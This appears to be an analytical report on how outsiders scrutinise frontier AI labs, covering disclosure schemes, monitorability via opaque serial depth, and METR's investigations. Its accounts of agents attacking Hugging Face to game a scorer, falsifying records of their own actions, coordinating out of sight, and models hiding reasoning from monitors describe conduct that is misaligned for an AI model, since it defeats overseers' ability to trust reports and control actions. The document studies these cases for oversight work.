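A problem with limited disclosure is that the easiest figures in the table for labs to publish are the least informative about danger. Test scores leave out much of real research, and staff may misjudge how much time AI saves them. The figures on defects, subversion and major decisions are more informative about supervision, but labs have the strongest reasons to hide them. A lab free to choose which facts to disclose would probably choose the first two rows.

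Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Totals would help show trends, but they conceal little when there are only a few labs. If three labs report, each can subtract its own figure and work out the average of the other two. The public also cannot tell from a total whether subversion attempts are spread evenly or come mostly from one careless company.

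No single metric is enough. A larger role for AI in major decisions might be harmless if its work is reliable, but worrying if defects rose at the same time. Falling headcount is also ambiguous. A lab may employ more researchers as automation advances, because people become more valuable for the tasks AI cannot yet do.

### Reporting an architecture without showing it

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) shows how a lab might answer a question about the architecture of its models, one of its most closely guarded secrets. The proposal concerns designs that let a model reason without writing its reasoning down, like the "neuralese" that *AI 2040* warns about.

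A standard language model produces each token, a small piece of text, by passing numbers through a fixed number of layers, each of which uses the result of the one before. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. People and monitoring software can read this chain of thought too. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without an interpretable intermediate step. A design that feeds internal numbers back into the model can have a much greater depth, because the model can run through its layers many times without writing anything.

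Redwood's scheme would work as follows:

1. The company lists all its general-purpose internal models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes.
2. It calculates their depth by a method it publishes, and applies the same method to models whose weights anyone can download.
3. It reports the range of depths, ideally as multiples of the depth of a downloadable model. The report includes the greatest depth among models that see real use.
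4. An outside evaluator checks the report by interviewing employees, who can also contact the evaluator in confidence if they think it is false.

Suppose a lab reports that most of its models have one to two times the depth of a well-known downloadable model, but that one prototype has forty times. The evaluator could ask several engineers separately whether the list is complete and whether any other model feeds internal numbers back into itself. The engineers would not have to explain how the prototype works. The public would learn that the lab is developing a model that could do far more of its reasoning out of sight.

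Rivals would also learn that such a design had worked well enough for the lab to scale it up, and they might hurry to build their own. But if every lab reported low multiples, the labs would get the reassurance about neuralese that *AI 2040* expects from full openness, while revealing much less.

Interviews are a weaker check than inspection. If only five people know about a prototype, the evaluator may never interview them, and an honest engineer on another team would unknowingly confirm a false report. The confidential channel helps only if one of the five is willing to use it.

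The number also depends on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) illustrates this with a model that drafts a block of text and refines it over several passes. The upper bound on the model's depth is about 23,600 (1.1 times that of a comparable standard model) if people can understand the intermediate drafts, and about 608,000 (28.6 times) if they can't. A lab could make the same model look ordinary or alarming by choosing which assumption to use.

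*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a rule to settle such cases. A step counts as readable only if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there, and nobody has since expanded the range of outputs or changed the model to treat them as another type of data. An evaluator could apply this rule before training begins, using the architecture, the training plan and how the lab intends to run the model. However, ordinary reinforcement learning does not change the result, so opaque serial depth would stay the same even if the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while planning something else.

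For this reason, Redwood Research also wants companies to test whether they can train or prompt their models to hide their reasoning. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Redwood also admits that depth can miss some ways for AI agents to pass each other unreadable information. The full proposal therefore requires much of the access that embedded evaluators want, in addition to the single number it starts with.

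### What OpenAI's loss record revealed

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published figures that labs usually keep secret, showing how well its base models (models after pretraining but before post-training) had learned to predict text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he judged shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this. He proposed that labs agree on limits, based partly on these figures, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

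The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives a probability *p* that the next one is "chocolate". The loss for that word is −ln *p*, which is 1.39 if *p* is 25% and 0.69 if *p* is 50%. Log-perplexity is the average loss per word over a whole text, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

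OpenAI's chart covered 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and let METR calculate how fast pretraining was improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a new model typically gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it.

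METR could not tell from the chart what caused the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. In that case the jump might be a one-off. If AI had instead begun to speed up the research, the faster pace might continue or increase. The two explanations call for different policies. The jump might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and that its models do not all split text into tokens the same way, though he doubts that this explains the curve.

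More facts would help decide between these explanations. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) wants companies to publish data on how they measure progress in algorithms. Some methods help far more in large training runs than in small ones, so a lab's estimate of its progress depends on the size of the runs it compares.

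Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that downloadable reasoning models with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. If that held for the leading labs, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

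A lab could also manipulate the loss figure once a limit depended on it. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Someone would notice that trick, but subtler ones might work, so Larsen and colleagues would want technical auditors to read the training algorithms and datasets. Labs can publish a loss curve to inform the public without such checks, but rivals would be unlikely to rely on an unchecked curve to enforce a slowdown.

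OpenAI's example prompted Anthropic to follow. Cotra publicly hoped that other companies would publish their figures, and on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer did so. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), called Pachocki's article valuable and shared Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that the evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's report a month earlier included similar loss figures, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic can safely reveal more than its redactions suggested.

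### Questions nobody has thought to ask

The main objection to limited disclosure is that outsiders must know in advance what to ask. METR had this problem with its *Frontier Risk Report*, and a longer questionnaire does not solve it. None of the fifteen questions from Charnock and colleagues is about what a model's training rewarded. Anthropic could have answered all of them truthfully without mentioning the error that made rewards depend on its model's private reasoning.

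Supporters can reply that the questions can change. Charnock and colleagues expect to update their list as people learn more about internal models. After Anthropic's error became known, a regulator with a 90-day schedule could have asked every lab whether it had made the same mistake and received answers in about that time. OpenAI's loss record led researchers to ask for data on computing power and algorithms that few outsiders would have known to request before.

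Revision works well for problems that recur, but someone has to discover the first case. One proposal that Charnock and colleagues discuss would require a lab to report anything that undermines its existing safety case, even if nobody had asked about it. That could help, but the lab would decide what qualified, and it cannot report a fault its own staff have missed. An evaluator with broad access to one lab might find such a fault and turn it into a question that all the other labs could answer without opening their files.

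## What outsiders learned at each depth of access

Supporters of outside scrutiny generally assume that deeper access reveals problems that shallower access misses. By the autumn of 2026, outsiders had done enough work with different levels of access to test this. METR took part in all the main cases. It has an interest in showing that labs were right to give it access, though it has been unusually open about what it could not see. Because the cases involve different models and risks, asking what METR would probably have found in each case with less access is a better test than comparing the findings directly.

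### Reading a lab's documents

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how a small team checked the argument between August and October. The team saw the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 stayed below one of the company's danger thresholds.

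METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its judgement depended on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about misbehaving. Anthropic first replied that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning, and the report relied on Opus 4 being unable to do so on complex tasks.

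METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak reassurance. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

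A careful reader of the public report could have raised many of these issues. For example, Anthropic counted how easily users could trick Opus 4 as evidence that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, and METR replied that the two have little to do with each other. The correction about training required more than the public report, but only a written question and a follow-up. A regulator with a questionnaire might have obtained it too if she had also followed up.

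The next review was more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people inside the company used the model. In May, METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

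Yet METR agreed with the conclusion, and the decisive evidence came from outside the company. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. A reader of the public report could have criticised the survey's design, but probably only someone with the underlying answers would have noticed the miscount. Access to documents mainly let METR show that Anthropic's evidence was weaker than it looked, which is useful to know even when the conclusion is right.

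METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto this review but did not redact anything. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the reviewers also had extensive non-public data from a longer assessment of the company. They agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Internal data should help with such a judgement, because outsiders can't see most automated research. But the two reviews covered different subjects, so they don't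 show how much the additional data changed METR's opinion.

### Questions and internal models at four labs

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and combined questions with tests of internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote both the public report and a private report for each company. After the private reports, each company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

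METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. But they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

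Someone without private access could probably have reached the first half of this conclusion. Tests on public models already showed that agents could complete software projects that would take a person weeks. Companies' system cards also described agents that had cheated or exceeded their instructions on hard tasks.

The reassuring half depended more on information from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, calls information about the models' architecture crucial. According to this information, none of the labs' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitors that read the reasoning had a good chance of working. METR partly checked this by testing the models on four benchmarks without written reasoning, but it relied on the companies for the architecture itself. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the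 depth of its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

METR acknowledges that the terms of the exercise were generous to the companies. A company could leave for any reason, without METR telling the public, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

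METR made other compromises to stay on good terms with the companies. It challenged redactions only if they seemed important enough, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion. The report therefore describes the four labs as a group, and readers can't tell which had the weakest safeguards. But no company could block the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had allowed this. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

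In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found weaknesses in its monitoring that written answers would probably not have revealed.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three people investigate the break-in at Hugging Face: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their terms and findings. OpenAI set the period they could examine as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking contributed to their behaviour. METR took no payment, but used about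 $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

The investigators planned to stay for two days. Their first two drafts pointed out gaps in the data, and each time OpenAI invited them back, so they spent six days there over three visits. The investigation is the best available test of what more access adds, because the incident, the investigators and the questions stayed the same across the visits.

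| Visit | Main material | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more; part of the message board the agents had set up, then all of it late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and faster analysis | How agents reasoned about ethical limits; the main kinds of messages; that most of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts |
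| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, for a total of about 1,300 | The order of events; how hundreds of agents worked on joint projects; that some had falsified parts of the records of their own actions |

The investigators discovered the gap on their second visit, when they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only 3 of those to transcripts they had. OpenAI traced 6 with a more thorough search, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and put the traceable share at roughly 30%. Until then, the investigators had been studying less than a third of the attack, using transcripts OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion.

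After the third delivery, they sampled another 100 messages and linked 99 of them to agents in their collection. If those agents had written only 95% of the messages, a result this good would occur less than 4% of the time. The investigators could now be fairly sure they were seeing nearly the whole event. They also found that some of their earlier impressions had been wrong. For example, they had thought a recurring term referred to a phase of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They also had more time on each visit, so the additional data don't account for all of the improvement.

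### What the investigators added to OpenAI's account

About 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though three to six had briefly considered it.

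The investigators' most important finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their test without solving the tasks, and they wanted to make those answers look legitimate. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. The investigators found only small trials of this, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the scorer rather than people. Even so, an agent that falsifies its own record is a greater problem for oversight than one that copies an answer, because overseers also depend on those records.

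OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out the same day, 26 August. It describes agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident, though it acknowledges that most agents already had the answers and were worried about the scorer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credits the outside team with the number of agents and the clearer explanation of their motive. She also points out that OpenAI left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, which the outside team at least outlined. The comparison probably understates what the outsiders contributed, because OpenAI drew on their work for its own report.

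On other matters, OpenAI revealed much more than the investigators could. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had noticed the message board and unauthorized internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board again, and the employees on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI understood what had happened only on 19 and 20 July.

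The outside investigation covered none of this. The events of May and late July fell outside the dates OpenAI had set. The alert of 27 June fell within them, but the agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to fix it. The investigators also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. They learned a great deal about the agents but almost nothing about why the company failed to stop them. The excluded questions matter at least as much as what they learned for judging whether OpenAI can safely run such tests.

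OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these embarrassing facts voluntarily, but nobody outside the company has checked whether its list of missed warnings is complete. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

### What less access to OpenAI would have shown

The public would have learned of the break-in without any access to OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 29 July it published a technical account based on its own systems. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on those systems, but not how hundreds of agents had organised the attack or why they had joined.

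A questionnaire would probably have given the investigators something like OpenAI's own report, which is detailed and often frank. They would have missed much of what they learned from raw transcripts, unless OpenAI's staff had thought to look for the same things. If OpenAI had sent outsiders only its first selection of transcripts, they might have published a confident account that covered less than a third of the attack.

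Working on site may have mattered less to the investigators than having the data. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth, which they could have done by video. A secure remote connection to the same transcripts would probably have yielded most of the same findings, though perhaps more slowly. Working on site did make it easier to question busy researchers at short notice, and OpenAI might have hesitated to let such sensitive material leave its premises. Either way, the investigators could not have questioned the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it even for its own researchers.

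The investigators also now had far more data than three people could read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the assistants had lied. It ran twelve searches on the transcripts but lacked the time to read much of the results of three, including one for attempts to evade security checks. After the third visit, extra time would probably have helped METR more than extra files.

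OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the public report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

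### An incident Anthropic found while preparing for METR

Outside scrutiny can reveal problems before outsiders see any internal material. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases, covering about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of real organisations.

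In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed that the search had missed another set of tests in which models could reach the internet. One of these tests, run in January 2026 on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had led to a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

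In early August, Anthropic knew of three such incidents, so it could have answered a regulator's questionnaire honestly and still missed the fourth. The fourth came to light because Anthropic had to assemble raw records for someone else, which didn't require an evaluator on site. A regulator who demanded the same records remotely might well have prompted the same discovery. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic's staff corrected a mistake about training because METR wanted more detail, although METR didn't see the training records itself.

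This benefit depends on the company's honesty. METR did not know the fourth incident existed, so a company that wanted to hide it could have left those transcripts out. To catch such an omission, evaluators would need to search the company's records themselves, or at least check what they received against a reliable list of every test.

Anthropic also came to judge the incidents more harshly. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the tests were wrongly connected to the internet and the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After further experiments of its own, including some that examined the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had acted recklessly. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they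 wrote. Outsiders who had only the July report would have had little basis for correcting its interpretation.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms avoid two of the main restrictions at OpenAI, the fixed dates and the very short stay. METR could also find misbehaviour that Anthropic missed. Anthropic's wider search looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have found serious misbehaviour that stayed within the company's own systems. And when Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the known incidents, they missed the one it considered most worrying.

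## Who decides what the public is told

In the autumn of 2026, METR's staff could read far more at Anthropic than they could publish. The clearest case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had "unprecedented access to internal data", but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Readers therefore have an answer to an important question about AI but have to take much of it on trust.

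### What METR did and what it found

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

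According to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also supplied figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Few people outside a lab have seen such material.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project held this view, so it was apparently not unanimous.

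The main public evidence is a benchmark index. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

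METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It had two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration could be measurement error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on a growing number of tests, which makes further gains harder to measure.

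METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

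### What Anthropic removed

METR's report contains a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

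| Subject | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | AECI scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with ranges | Key intermediate measures |
| Algorithms | That faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI's contribution | A guess of about 80%, and that AI cannot yet do the most important training work alone | The reasons for believing AI is the main cause |
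| Bottlenecks | That METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration | The details |
| Future models | That Anthropic supplied forecasts | The forecasts |

Readers can examine the benchmark evidence for the pace, but they can check very little of what METR concluded about causes and bottlenecks. Those conclusions matter more for what happens next because, as with the jump in OpenAI's loss figures, a one-off improvement would fade, whereas automated research could keep raising the pace.

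METR says that its table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, though it found some hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they wouldn't if Anthropic could delete passages without disclosure.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That reading may go too far, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Full publication might have been as likely to start a dispute as to settle one. But more people could then have taken part in the discussion, and METR learned from its *Frontier Risk Report* that many new considerations come up once it can talk to more colleagues.

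METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. This gives it a reason to complain politely, so it may be less content with the result than its wording suggests.

### How good Anthropic's reason is

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is convincing for some of the evidence. Suppose the intermediate measures showed that most of the gain came from reinforcement learning and very little from pretraining. A rival would then know where to move its staff and computing power, even without learning Anthropic's methods. Knowing that a certain approach had not yet reached its limits would help a rival in the same way.

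The reason is less convincing for evidence about AI's part in the research. Anthropic had already published figures on this in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Some of METR's reasoning about causes may have depended on training secrets, but it is hard to believe that all of it did. Anthropic can also quickly change its mind about what rivals may see. A month after METR's report, the company published its own loss curve.

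Anthropic also had other interests at stake. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and that Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace while METR was still at work. Investors might welcome rapid progress, but detailed evidence that AI was driving it might attract regulators. Anthropic did not immediately comment when the reporters asked.

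No public evidence shows that Anthropic used its redactions to hide bad news, and some suggests it didn't. Anthropic let METR report that the company was speeding up just as its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all.

### Which terms governed the work

Accounts of what Anthropic may remove differ. METR writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" for this assessment. EconoTimes, describing the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, mentions only "certain sensitive findings". In that announcement, Anthropic referred to information that would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

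The broader right applied to the November assessment, as METR says at the top of both the report and the companion review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The dates may explain the difference. METR started work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge and two months before the announcement, so the two organisations had probably settled the terms by then. METR's other autumn review gives this some support. Jurkovic and colleagues also agreed to their work before the announcement, under terms that even let Anthropic veto publication, and expected different terms for future work.

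Narrower terms might not have kept much of the evidence from being removed. Anthropic gives computing power and training as its examples of commercially sensitive information, and estimates of algorithmic progress or forecasts of a future model would easily fit that description. Narrower terms would mainly protect facts that are embarrassing but useless to a competitor. The broad right lets Anthropic remove such a fact simply because nobody has published it, while a narrower one would require Anthropic to explain what harm publication would do.

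### The August report in two versions

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and Brinsa compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

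According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two", which seems right. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but a reader might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have suspected that the company thought the speed-up might already have passed two.

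The factor of 2 also mattered for Anthropic's own rules. According to Cotra, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it has promised to take as its models improve, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is reached when capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers could therefore take "not yet by a factor of 2" as an assurance that the threshold was some way off.

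Knowing that Anthropic's estimate was just below two, or that the company thought it might already have passed two, would not help a rival build a better model. Concern about helping other developers therefore cannot explain why Anthropic left the uncertainty out of the public version. It may have just wanted a short sentence. The public learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both versions and Anthropic left the comparison in METR's report when it could have removed it.

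### A check that Anthropic dropped

A company can also keep something from the public by removing it from the evaluators' assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

This is hard to reconcile with what the company had promised. In September, Anthropic named the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public needs to know about. It published a snapshot of its own figures and said that embedded evaluators would monitor metrics like these. The METR team was the first that could have done so. Without its check, readers have only Anthropic's word for the figure, and a company that says it puts safety first benefits if the safety share looks large.

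There may be a harmless explanation, such as a shortage of time or data that were hard to sort into two categories, since a fine-tuning project can easily make a model both safer and more useful. Because METR disclosed the change, people can at least ask Anthropic for its reasons. If METR and Anthropic had narrowed the scope before work began, probably nobody outside would have known that the question had been on the list.

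### What a reader can infer

When a reader can't see the evidence, how much a conclusion should change her mind depends mostly on how reliable she thinks the evaluator is. Suppose she believed before November that there was a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. She thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. METR's report should then raise her estimate to about 73%, which is 0.4 × 0.8 divided by (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). If she thinks the two figures are 60% and 40%, because the methods are crude or the evaluator is too close to the company, her estimate should rise only to 50%. Two readers who disagree about these figures could normally check the data, but here they can only argue about how reliable METR is.

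There are decent reasons to trust METR on this question. It seems to have reported a result it did not expect, which makes it more credible. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

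METR has also been willing to contradict Anthropic. In its May review of the company's February report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the low-risk conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. Readers who doubted METR in May could examine much of the outside evidence that had persuaded it to accept that conclusion, whereas the decisive evidence in November was inside the company.

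Other figures support the same conclusion, though most of them also come from Anthropic. Mowshowitz cites estimates from the company's system cards of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. He notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change in the general pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes internal models, which outsiders cannot test.

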